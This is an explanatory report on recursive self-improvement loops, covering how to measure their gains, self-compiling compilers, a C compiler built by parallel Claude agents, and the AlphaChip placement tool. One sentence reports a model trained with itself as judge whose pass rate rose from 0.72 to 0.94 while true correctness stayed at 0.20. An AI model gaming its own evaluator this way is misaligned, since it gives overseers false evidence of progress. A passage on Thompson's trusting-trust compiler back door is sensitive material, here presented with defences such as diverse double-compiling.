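# Recursive self-improvement loops in machine learning, from compilers and chip layout tools to model-generated training data

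## What an improvement loop is and how its gains are measured

An improvement loop is a process in which a system's output helps improve that system, its successor, or the tools that make it. Such loops predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Programmers use a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, to compile its own next version. Engineers lay out new chips with software that runs on existing chips. More recently, AI developers have begun using AI models to write training examples, code and experiments for later models.

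This report uses four terms from machine learning throughout. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs on example data score well. Training compute is the total amount of calculation in a training run. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models.

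### Where the idea comes from

The modern argument begins with the statistician Good (1965), who observed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". John von Neumann had a similar idea in the late 1940s. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he supposed that machines below a certain complexity could only build simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

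The name came later. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early text on how to make advanced AI benevolent, used the term "recursive self-enhancement". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), which lists the field's vocabulary by date, traces "recursive self-improvement" to a chapter Yudkowsky published in 2007.

People have since used the phrase to mean different things. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, required the system to get "better at getting better". In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic applied the phrase to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. That same month Clark also allowed a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI companies speeds up and the speed-up compounds.

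A loop can be fully autonomous without getting better at improving, and the reverse is also possible. It could run for years without human involvement and never improve its method of finding improvements, whereas a laboratory full of people can become better at research every year.

### The parts of a loop

The improver is the part of a loop that proposes changes. It may be a person, a search program or a model. The evaluator decides which changes to keep. The next pass starts from what was kept, which may be code, weights, written instructions or a chip layout. A turn is one complete pass, from the current system to the next one in use, and the gain per turn is how much the system improves on a stated measure.

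Some evaluators can be trusted much more than others. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, checks correctness by fixed rules. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "judge" for an evaluator that is trained or prompted for the job and lacks a verifier's guarantees. The survey treats the evaluator as the part the rest depends on, because "better" has no meaning until something defines it.

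In an invented example, a language model repairs faulty programs, guided by a page of written instructions. Its developers have 100 faulty programs for practice and hold back another 100. At the start, the system repairs 50 programs in each set.

In the first turn, the model reads its own failures and writes four new versions of the page. A test suite runs the system with each version on the practice set, and the scores are 48, 51, 53 and 56. The best version replaces the old page if it scores higher, so the page that scored 56 goes into use. In the second turn, the model writes four new versions of that page, which score 52, 55, 56 and 58, and the one that scored 58 replaces it. The gains on the practice set are 6 points in the first turn and 2 in the second.

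Then the developers unlock the other 100 programs and run all three pages on them. The original page repairs 50, the page from the first turn 53, and the page from the second 54. This is a held-out test, meaning that its tasks played no part in choosing what to keep, and the total gain it measures is 4 instead of 8. The gain shrank even though nobody cheated, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one, and some of that luck does not carry over to new tasks.

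The example is a closed loop because people make no decisions during those two turns, although they chose the tasks and wrote the rule. It would be partly closed if an engineer approved each page before use. Most of the work that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed is intermediate, with an automatic signal scoring the changes and people auditing the outcome and deciding whether to release it.

### Tools, successors and better improvers

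If the program-repair system speeds up a hospital's booking software, the booking software improves but the repair system stays the same. Yampolskiy, borrowing a term from Yudkowsky, classifies this as non-recursive optimization, because one component does the optimizing and a different one is optimized. Much of what people have called AI improving AI starts as one tool improving another. *Examples of AI Improving AI* (Woodside, 2023) listed 39 cases by October 2023, including AI-designed circuits for graphics chips and prompts that one model refines for another. The tool that makes the improvement can benefit only indirectly, for instance if the new chip later runs the design software faster.

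A system can also improve its successor, as the repair system does when it rewrites its own page. The successor repairs more programs, but the scores don't show whether it also writes better pages. In a 2010 version of Good's argument, the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly assumed that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called this the proportionality thesis. Under this assumption, a series of slightly better successors leads to a vastly better one, but without it the improvements may shrink and eventually stop.

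In the remaining case, the system becomes better at improving. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that runs faster because someone buys it more memory has not become better at improving itself, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory might have. An improver can be better than its predecessor and still find less to improve, because the easy changes have already been made. The definition therefore should not include Yampolskiy's further claim that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns.

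Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for loops that change different things. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems this way. The loop changes part of the system that runs it in 52 of the studies, a component that the system uses later in 25, and a separate target in 13.

### Three series of gains

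The gain from a single turn says little about the next. The table follows three invented loops, each starting from a performance of 100.

| Turn | Gains stop | Gains shrink | Gains grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 (+20%) | 120 (+20%) | 105 (+5%) |
| 2 | 120 (0%) | 132 (+10%) | 115.5 (+10%) |
| 3 | 120 (0%) | 138.6 (+5%) | 138.6 (+20%) |
| 4 | 120 (0%) | 142.1 (+2.5%) | 194.0 (+40%) |
| 5 | 120 (0%) | 143.8 (+1.25%) | 349.3 (+80%) |

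A loop whose gains stop makes one improvement and then only reproduces itself. If each gain is half the one before, performance approaches a ceiling, here just under 146, however many turns follow. Yampolskiy's illustration of this kind is a program that optimizes its own source code and becomes perhaps 20% faster after the first application, 3% faster after the second, and soon no faster at all. He did not measure these figures. Each turn makes the next one more productive only in the right-hand column.

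After three turns, the loop with shrinking gains and the loop with growing gains both reach 138.6. Someone who saw only that number and divided the gain by three would conclude that both loops improve at the same rate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots and other machines that act in the world, warns against this calculation.

Even the full series of gains can mislead. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, gains must shrink near the top even if the improver is getting better. Turns can also vary in length. If each turn takes twice as long as the last, a growing gain per turn does not necessarily mean faster progress per month.

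### Five claims and the evidence for them

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that researchers might make when they study an improvement loop. One is about the finished product, and the other four are about the process that made it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the initial one | A gain on held-out tasks, an independent grader, equal budgets for both systems | A gain on the tasks that guided the loop |
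| Accumulation: performance rises over successive turns | A score for each retained version on one fixed held-out set | A held-out test at the end only |
| Repeatability: the loop produces gains again from the same start | At least two independent reruns of the whole loop, with held-out scores and their spread | Several tests of one finished system |
| Better improver: a later improver makes better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better product, a longer run, or a system that is able to edit its improver |
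| Compounding: the improver's advantage itself grows | Repeated swap tests over a stated number of turns, with total cost | A few turns of rising scores |

A loop can support a later claim without supporting the earlier ones. It can end with a repeatable gain even if performance dips halfway, and a later improver can be better than an earlier one even if the run that produced it made no overall progress. Many useful systems have an improver that never changes, and they can still support the claims of a better product, accumulation and repeatability.

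Held-out tasks matter because a loop that keeps the best score it has seen can appear to improve by chance. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and accepts a change whenever its score beats the best so far. If the scores vary only by independent random error, Chen and colleagues calculate, the loop will accept 4.2 changes on average. The final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations of that error. With an error of 3 points, the score rises by 7.5 points without any real improvement, and this false gain grows with the number of changes tried. The expected gain on a held-out test would be zero. Real errors on a shared set of tasks are correlated, so the 7.5-point figure is only a reference point.

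Fresh tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the loop's evaluator. In one experiment, a model was trained with itself as the judge. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were exactly correct, which the loop had no access to, stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers.

The better-improver claim has a different problem, which more data of the same sort cannot fix. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so each improver works only on the system of its own turn. Chen and colleagues give an example in which systems A and B both score zero, but any improver will gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the early improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good even though the two improvers are identical.

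A swap test separates the improver's effect from that of the starting system. The experimenter gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the resulting systems on held-out tasks. If g(s, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on system s, the later improver is better at s when g(s, I_later) is larger than g(s, I_earlier). The starting systems must be identical, because systems with equal scores, like A and B above, can still differ. A common substitute compares a full run in which the improver may change with one in which it stays frozen. This measures whether letting the improver change helped, but it does not isolate the improver's effect, because the improvers in the two runs soon work on different systems.

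If the experimenter asked the later version of the program-repair system to revise the original page, it could copy in the better page it already works from. A fairer test would give both versions a blank page for a new job, such as writing database queries. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) addresses the same confusion between accumulated experience and a better way of improving. It proposes having the updated improver revise itself twice from the same parent, once with new knowledge and once with its earlier knowledge frozen, then testing both resulting improvers on the same task.

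*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds the condition that the later improver must produce a positive gain of its own. Otherwise, an improver that lost one point could qualify just because its predecessor lost five.

Only 4 of the 26 studies that claim a better improver report a test with identical starts and matched budgets. One of these tests used MetaRSI, a system that revises its own improver. The original improver worked on one copy of a released system and the updated improver on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. A comparable trial of AIDE² compared a machine-discovered research agent with a human-engineered one. They scored 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each, a result the paper calls inconclusive. One positive result supports the claim of a better improver under the tested conditions, but evidence of compounding would require the advantage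 to widen over repeated tests.

### Why a large gain in one part can be a small gain overall

A better improver may still leave the calendar almost unchanged, because proposing changes is only one part of a turn. The arithmetic is Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of the total time that an improvement affects, and s the factor by which that share becomes faster. The unaffected share still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s, so

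speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose an AI team's turns last ten weeks: three weeks of writing code, five of waiting for training runs, and two of testing and deciding. A new coding model makes the code-writing, which is 30% of the turn (p = 0.3), ten times faster (s = 10). The turn shrinks from 10 weeks to 7.3, a speed-up of 1.37. The next coding model makes the code-writing ten times faster again, but the turn only shrinks to 7.03 weeks, a speed-up of about 4%. Even if writing code took no time, the turn would still last seven weeks.

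The law assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but a team that can write code quickly may take on more work. It might write ten versions of an experiment where it used to write one, and get a better system from each turn rather than a faster turn. That gain would appear in the held-out score, not in the schedule. If the work does stay the same, faster coding and training cannot make a turn more than five times faster. Even if both took no time, two of the original ten weeks would still go to testing and deciding.

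## Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates a whole program into machine instructions, which are numeric codes for small steps such as adding two numbers, before the program runs. An interpreter instead reads the source and carries it out piece by piece, which is usually slower. Most compilers also optimise the program, rearranging it to give the same results in less time or space.

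For many languages, an earlier version of the compiler compiles the next one, and programmers have worked this way since 1958. The loop is simple enough to identify exactly where the gains come from and when they stop.

### Getting the first one to run

If the only compiler for a new language exists as source code in that language, nothing can compile it. Programmers call solving this problem bootstrapping.

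In 1958, Harry Huskey and his colleagues at the US Navy Electronics Laboratory built a compiler that could compile itself for NELIAC, a dialect of the early language ALGOL. They first wrote a simplified compiler in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions. They then rewrote the compiler in NELIAC, translated it with the assembly version, and used the result to compile the same NELIAC source. After that they no longer needed the assembly version. Later they used the compiler on the Navy's computer to produce a version for a different machine, the CDC 1604, where that version compiled itself.

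In 1962, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp. Lisp already had an interpreter, so they ran the compiler slowly inside it and gave the compiler its own source code as input. The output was the same compiler in machine language.

### Three builds and a fixed point

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC) is a free compiler for C and several other languages. According to its installation guide, building GCC on an ordinary machine compiles it three times by default. The compiler already on the machine compiles the new source to produce stage 1. Stage 1 compiles the same source to produce stage 2, which compiles it again to produce stage 3. The build then compares stages 2 and 3, which should in theory match, according to the GCC manual.

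The reason takes three lines. Write S for the new source, K₀ for the old compiler, and K(S) for the program that compiler K produces from S. Then

K₁ = K₀(S), K₂ = K₁(S), K₃ = K₂(S).

K₁ and K₂ contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But both carry out the procedure that S describes, so they give the same output for the same input. Given S as input, K₁(S) = K₂(S), which means K₂ = K₃. The compiler has reached a fixed point, and further builds would produce the same file.

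The argument assumes that the old compiler translated S correctly and that the output depends on nothing except the source. If stages 2 and 3 differ, the installation guide warns, stage 2 has normally compiled GCC wrongly, and developers should treat this as a potentially serious bug. (On a few systems the files always look different, and the comparison means nothing.)

The speed gain is limited for the same reason. Suppose the new source contains an optimisation, missing from the old compiler, that makes compiled programs run 20% faster.

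| Compiler | Compiled by | Has the optimisation in its own instructions | Time to compile the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Old compiler | No | 60 seconds |
| Stage 2 | Stage 1 | Yes | 50 seconds |
| Stage 3 | Stage 2 | Yes | 50 seconds |

Stage 1 can apply the optimisation to other programs but has not benefited from it. Stage 2 has, but further rounds of compilation bring no more gain because the compiler's source stays the same. By contrast, Yampolskiy's imagined program, which rewrites its own source, still improved by a few per cent on its second pass.

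The next gain has to come from a change to the source, and people have usually written those changes. One turn of the improvement loop therefore runs from one release to the next, and compiling GCC three times does not count as three turns. Developers are the improver, and test suites and maintainers' judgement together serve as the evaluator.

### Tuning a compiler on its own work

A compiler can get a little more speed from compiling itself, with no change to its source, if it has information that the source does not contain. Much of a large program's speed depends on which parts run often, and profile-guided optimisation measures this. The developer runs the program on a typical job, counts how often each branch and function executes, and then recompiles the program using those counts.

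GCC has a build option that optimizes GCC itself with profiling data. It builds a version of the compiler with execution counters, uses that version to compile GCC, and optimizes the final build based on the counts. The installation guide reports a speedup of about 7% when compiling C programs, measured on an old version, GCC 3.3.

In *BOLT*, Panchenko, Auler and colleagues (2018) present a tool they built at Facebook to rearrange finished machine code. It records which branches the processor takes, then moves frequently used blocks next to each other so the processor finds its next instructions in fast memory more often. They tested it on GCC and on Clang, the C and C++ compiler of the LLVM project.

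The BOLT paper tests a baseline version of Clang that had compiled itself and another built with profile-guided and link-time optimisation, the second of which optimises across source files as it joins them into one program. BOLT rearranged the code in each version using a recording of how it ran while compiling GCC. The paper then compares how quickly all four versions build Clang. BOLT made the already optimised Clang 15.0% faster. In a similar test on GCC, it gave a 7.45% speedup on top of profile-guided optimisation. The largest gains the paper reports for the two compilers are 20.4% on top of the other methods and 52.1% without them.

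These gains are held-out in a modest sense, since BOLT learned from one job and the gains were measured on another. The optimised Clang executed only 0.7% fewer instructions, but it had 44.3% fewer taken branches. A second round on the same source would record much the same behaviour, so there is little reason to expect another 15% gain.

A profile can also make a program slower if the program later takes a different path through its code. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) built artificial programs whose path they could control. They collected a profile on one path, then tested Clang's output on increasingly different paths. Close to the profiled path, the programs often ran twice as fast as they did when compiled without a profile, but this advantage shrank as the paths diverged. In the largest program, the profiled version eventually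 ran slower than the ordinary one.

### Wirth's measure

Adding an optimisation to a self-compiling compiler gives it more source code to translate and more work to do in every compilation, but may also make the compiler itself run faster. The time the compiler takes to compile itself measures the combined effect.

Niklaus Wirth, the designer of Pascal, used this number. He later worked on the language and system Oberon at ETH Zurich, which his former student Michael Franz described in an essay. *Oberon – The Overlooked Jewel* presents Wirth as a builder of whole systems who put simplicity first. To weigh costs against benefits, Wirth took "the compiler's self-compilation speed as a measure of the compiler's quality", according to a passage from the essay that Perry (2021) discussed on an Ada newsgroup. Franz did not know where the idea came from and thought Wirth might have invented it.

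Programmers often retell this as a stricter rule, that an optimisation stays only if it saves at least as much time as it adds when the compiler compiles itself. The quoted passage describes a measure but does not state that rule. Perry, who had first told the story from memory, conceded that he had slightly misremembered it. Still, the rule follows if one rejects every change that worsens the measure.

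Suppose a compiler takes 10 seconds to compile itself. One optimisation adds 5% to the compiler's work but makes compiled code 8% faster. Self-compilation then takes 10 × 1.05 / 1.08 = 9.7 seconds, so the developers keep the optimisation. They reject another that adds 10% to the work and makes compiled code only 3% faster, because self-compilation would take 10.7 seconds.

Judging an optimisation by whether it helps the compiler compile itself faster is easy and hard to dispute, but it measures the effect on only one program. Compilers do little arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, so an optimisation that doubled the speed of weather simulations could fail the test.

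GCC's developers have accepted slower compilation in exchange for faster compiled programs. Da Silva and colleagues compiled the same artificial program with GCC 5 and GCC 14, released nine years apart, and GCC 14 took about 42% longer. If both compilers were built the usual way, each had compiled itself, so the 42% already includes any speed GCC 14 gained from its own better optimiser.

### Eighteen years to double

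In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. He based this rough estimate on optimised code running about four times as fast as unoptimised code, which is two doublings over some 36 years of compiler research.

In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the experiment Proebsting had suggested, comparing optimised and unoptimised versions of a standard set of programs on one workstation. On average, optimisation made integer-heavy programs 3.3 times as fast and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains come to about 2.8% and 4.9% a year. He put the gain from hardware over the same period at 60% a year.

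Scott acknowledged a weakness in the method. Even with optimisation switched off, his C compiler used techniques that the first compilers lacked, so the ratio understates what compiler research has achieved. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, reject the comparison altogether because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. They still think 4% a year is probably too high. A proper test would run the same programs on the same machine and change only the compiler. This is hard to do over decades because old compilers stop working on new systems.

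Two later studies compare compiler versions about a decade apart. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compared LLVM 2.7 from 2010 with LLVM 11 from 2020 on a single graphics library. The newer version took about twice as long to compile the library and produced code that ran mostly 10–20% faster, while Proebsting's law predicted 50%. Its author calls the test unscientific, and the library was already hand-tuned, which left a compiler little to improve. In the comparison of GCC versions by da Silva and colleagues, run time at a high optimisation setting fell by about 27%, which makes the program 1.37 times as fast.

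| Comparison | Years | Speed of compiled code | Gain per year | Compile time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, whole-number programs | 45 | 3.3× | 2.8% | – |
| Scott, scientific programs | 45 | 8.1× | 4.9% | – |
| *On Proebsting's Law*, LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 10 | 1.1–1.2× | 1–2% | about 2× |
| da Silva and colleagues, GCC 5 to 14 | 9 | 1.37× | 3.6% | 1.42× |

The yearly figures in the last two rows are calculated from the reported totals. The figures in all four rows are within a factor of about five of each other, which is decent agreement for such different tests. All of them are well below the rate at which hardware improved in Scott's day.

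New compiler releases do not always make every program faster. *Performance Regression in LLVM* compared LLVM releases up to version 20 and found that version 20 produced the fastest code for six of eight benchmark programs at one common optimisation setting, but for only four at a higher setting. One program ran fastest when compiled with version 8.

A new compiler has far more room for improvement than a mature one. Programmers using the young language V can compile a program with V's own compiler, which does almost no optimisation, or translate it into C, which an established compiler then optimises. In tests by da Silva and colleagues, the same program took about 3,200 seconds when compiled directly and 270 when compiled through C. Compiler developers can achieve most of that twelvefold gain early, with well-known techniques, and then make improvements of a few per cent a year for decades.

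Lopes and Regehr give several reasons for the slow pace. Many of the problems inside an optimiser are intractable, and a compiler has very little time to work on them. Optimisations also enable and block one another in ways that are hard to predict, and developers spend much of their time on bugs, new languages and new processors. Lopes and Regehr propose relying more on search. A search program, the improver in this loop, would look for code that the compiler handles badly and find a more efficient equivalent. A solver, which is a verifier in the full sense, would prove that the two always give the same result, and the compiler would gain a new rule. The Go compiler already has a simple rule of this kind, which replaces x XOR (x XOR y) with y.

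### Learned decisions

Machine learning entered compilers through safer decisions, where every option produces a correct program but some produce a better one. One such decision is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's body. Inlining saves the call and can expose further simplifications, but many copies make the program larger. Compilers have traditionally made this decision using rules of thumb that developers wrote and adjusted by hand.

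*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced these rules in LLVM with a small trained model for cases where the goal is a small program. Both training methods tried out decisions and reinforced those that led to smaller files. The compiled programs were up to 7% smaller than with LLVM's most aggressive size setting. The model also worked on programs outside its training set and on the original programs after developers had changed them for months, which suggests that it was not tuned too closely to one body of code.

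The evaluator only has to count bytes, not check each inlining decision for correctness, because a bad decision wastes space but can't break the program. But producing smaller files doesn't make a compiler better at training the next inlining model, so the gain doesn't feed back. AlphaDev, which searches for faster routines, belongs with automated search, which has its own section below. So do language models that write compiler heuristics, as in *Magellan* (2026), or shrink code directly, by 3% to 8.5% in the results that *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) collects.

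### A compiler from a team of agents

In February 2026, AI agents wrote a whole compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project, which he ran at Anthropic. Sixteen copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on shared code. Whenever one finished a task, a simple script started it on another. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

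The compiler could build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and a bootable Linux kernel for three families of processors. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler. But it relied on GCC for one part of the Linux build for ordinary PCs, because its own output for that part was too large. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiler output into a runnable file, were also still unreliable.

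The compiler produced slow programs. Even with all its optimisations on, they were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off, although Carlini had put one agent in charge of efficient output. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and said it resembled "a competent textbook implementation", as Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the evaluator. The agents solved whatever problem the tests defined, he writes, so the tests had to be nearly perfect. The kernel was the hardest case, because it either boots or fails as a whole, and all sixteen agents kept running into the same bug. He solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random remainder with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in the files the new compiler had built, and different agents could work on different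 files. The agents had no internet access, but they had unlimited use of GCC, which people had spent decades correcting.

Unlike Hart and Levin's compiler, the one the agents wrote cannot compile itself, because it is written in Rust and compiles C. It did not make Claude any better either, but Claude did improve from one release to the next. Carlini had given the same task to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models barely managed a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but could not compile any large project. All the models started from scratch, as in a swap test, but Carlini does not say that they had equal budgets. Even Opus 4.6 often broke old features when it added new ones toward the end.

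### Traits that the source does not show

The comparison of stages 2 and 3 can miss a flaw in the compiler, because it shows only that the compiler reproduces itself, and the compiler can reproduce the flaw too.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a compiler can retain information that no longer appears in its source. He gave a harmless example involving \v, the C notation for a control character whose code is 11. To add this notation to a compiler, a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still translates \v to 11 because it gets the value from the compiler that compiled it.

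A hidden defect or a deliberate back door can persist in the same way. If the compiled program adds the trait whenever it compiles its own source, then reading the source reveals nothing, and rebuilding from clean source does not help. (Language models can hand down traits through training data, by a different mechanism that a later section covers.)

One remedy is diverse double-compiling, which David A. Wheeler worked out in the 2000s. It checks a suspect compiler, A, using a compiler from an unrelated line, T. A is supposedly the result of source S compiling itself. The investigator compiles S with T to get X, then compiles S with X to get Y. X contains different instructions from A, but it does what S describes, so Y should match A bit for bit, by the same reasoning as GCC's comparison. If it doesn't, either A contains something that did not come from S, or the build depends on something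 besides the source.

T can be slow and produce poor code, as long as it compiles S correctly and does not carry the same trait. A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

Bootstrappable builds address the problem by removing the inherited program. The builder starts from a seed small enough for a person to check by hand, uses it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeats the process until they have a modern compiler. Since 2022, the Linux distribution Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte seed. The intermediate steps are difficult because new compilers often need fairly recent compilers to build them. For instance, GCC 4.7 is the last version that the small compiler tcc can build, so maintainers of a chain that uses tcc have to keep that old release working on current machines and use it to build the newer ones.

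## Chips designed on earlier chips

Chipmakers design each generation of chips with software that runs on earlier chips. A compiler can rebuild itself in hours, but a new chip has to be manufactured, so each cycle of the loop takes years. Programs have done parts of the design work since the 1960s, and since about 2020 some of them have learned from earlier designs.

### From a description to a wafer

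Designers start with a hardware description, code that defines what a circuit does on each tick of its clock. Logic synthesis turns this into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, small circuits that each carry out a simple logical operation. The rest are macros, large ready-made parts such as blocks of memory. Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. The factory builds the chip layer by layer on a silicon wafer, using patterned plates called masks to control where light falls.

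| Step | Result | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic synthesis | A netlist | Commercial programs since the late 1980s |
| Floorplanning | Positions of the macros | Programs since the 1960s, but experts still did much of it in 2020 |
| Placement | Positions of the standard cells | Programs since the 1960s |
| Routing | Paths of the wires | Programs since the 1960s |
| Mask making | Plates for each layer | Software that corrects for optical blur since the 1990s |

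Macros have been the hardest part to automate, although there are typically fewer than 1,000 to place, according to *Towards Machine Learning for Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2022). A program can treat a tiny standard cell as a point and move it smoothly, but a macro is so large that moving it can force everything nearby to move too.

### Placement by simulated annealing

In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published simulated annealing, with chip placement as one of their examples. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal settle into an orderly structure. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works on a chip. The program makes a random change to a layout, such as swapping two macros, and measures the effect on a cost such as total wire length. It keeps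 every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise it, with a probability that in the standard version is

P = e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a number called the temperature, which the program gradually lowers. Suppose a swap adds 2 units of wire. The program accepts it 61% of the time when T is 4, but only 2% of the time when T is 0.5. Early in the run it can therefore escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve, and by the end it accepts almost nothing but improvements.

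Measuring the wires exactly would require routing the whole chip after every change, so programs estimate each wire's length as half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around the points it connects. If the points are at (1, 1), (4, 3) and (2, 6), the rectangle is 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

Annealing produces good layouts, but Mirhoseini and colleagues write that it was too slow for the circuits of the 1990s. Later programs modeled components as objects connected by springs or as electric charges that repel each other. RePlAce, a leading academic program in 2020, uses the charge model. All of these methods start from scratch on each new chip.

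### AlphaChip

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes a method, developed by a team at Google, that carries experience over from one chip to the next. Google later named it AlphaChip. The method trains a neural network, called the agent, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes those that led to a high reward more likely.

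The agent places macros one at a time, largest first, on a grid that averages about 30 rows and 30 columns. Before each move it receives the state: the netlist, the sizes and types of the components, the partial layout, and the macro to place next. Its action is to choose a grid cell, and a filter rules out any cell where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. After the last macro, a spring-based method positions the standard cells in clusters, and the agent receives its only reward:

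R = −W − λC − γD.

W is the estimated wire length. C measures congestion, or how much of the available wiring space the wires would need, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. D measures how tightly the components are packed. The *Nature* paper set both λ and γ to 0.01.

This reward is a proxy for power, speed and area, the qualities engineers want to improve. Commercial design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate these for one layout, but the agent needs tens of thousands of layouts scored, ideally in a few milliseconds each.

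Before working on a new chip, the agent is trained on earlier ones. Part of the network first learned to predict the reward for 10,000 layouts. The agent then trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks, which are chip modules such as memory controllers. For each new block, the team trained the agent further for up to six hours.

Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared agents trained on 2, 5 and 20 blocks. They gave each agent the same new block and the same number of hours, and the agents trained on more blocks produced better layouts. This is close to a swap test, although the team scored the layouts with the agent's own cost function.

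The main results cover five new blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for training and running AI models. Engineers had spent months making the comparison layouts for the previous TPU. The slowest signal was less late in all five of AlphaChip's layouts. Four layouts had a smaller area, three used less power and three had a shorter wire length, but the total of all timing errors was larger in three. The biggest gain was on a block where area fell by 16% and power by 12%. RePlAce finished in under an hour, but three of its five layouts were unusable. The team had run it largely with default settings and without its option to optimise timing.

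Google has used AlphaChip in its products since then. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU. They also list seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, the wires in AlphaChip's layouts were 3.2% shorter than those in the engineers' layouts for the v5e and 6.2% shorter for Trillium.

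These rising figures could mean that AlphaChip improves with each TPU generation. It practises on blocks from previous TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, so it had more to learn from each time. But the blocks also changed between generations, and no published test compares earlier and later versions of AlphaChip on the same TPU blocks. The number of layouts also depends on how much the TPU team trusts AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues write that the team took a long time to accept its work, even after it had outperformed people on the metrics.

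Engineers could also choose where to use it. According to slides by Guadarrama, who worked on the tool at Google, its layouts were better than the experts' on 26 of 37 TPU v5 blocks, equal on seven and worse on four. A tool like this can improve a chip even if its layouts are often worse, as long as people keep the better layout for each block.

The published version of AlphaChip ran on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), so a better TPU would not have made it faster. Layout is also a small part of what makes a new TPU better. Google put Trillium's peak computing speed at 4.7 times that of v5e and attributed the increase to larger arithmetic units and a faster clock. Wires that are 6% shorter can account for little of that increase.

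### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first challenge came from inside Google. *Stronger Baselines*, a 2022 draft, claimed that a well-built version of simulated annealing outperformed the new method. Google did not publish it. According to Goldie and colleagues, a review committee found that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method independently in a study that later became *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They did not have Google's TPU blocks, so they used other designs, and they had to reconstruct two parts of the method that Google had released only as compiled programs. They trained the agent from scratch on each design and concluded that simulated annealing and human experts did better.

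In June 2023 Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the design-software company Synopsys, posted a critique comparing the *Nature* paper with these two studies, without running new experiments. He alleged selective reporting and irreproducible methods, and suggested that test data had probably leaked into training. Goldie and colleagues deny this, and object that he did not disclose co-authoring the Google draft.

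*Nature* began an investigation in September 2023. A year later it removed its warning note and published an addendum in which the Google team gave more detail on the method. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". Google also released the weights of an agent trained on 20 TPU blocks.

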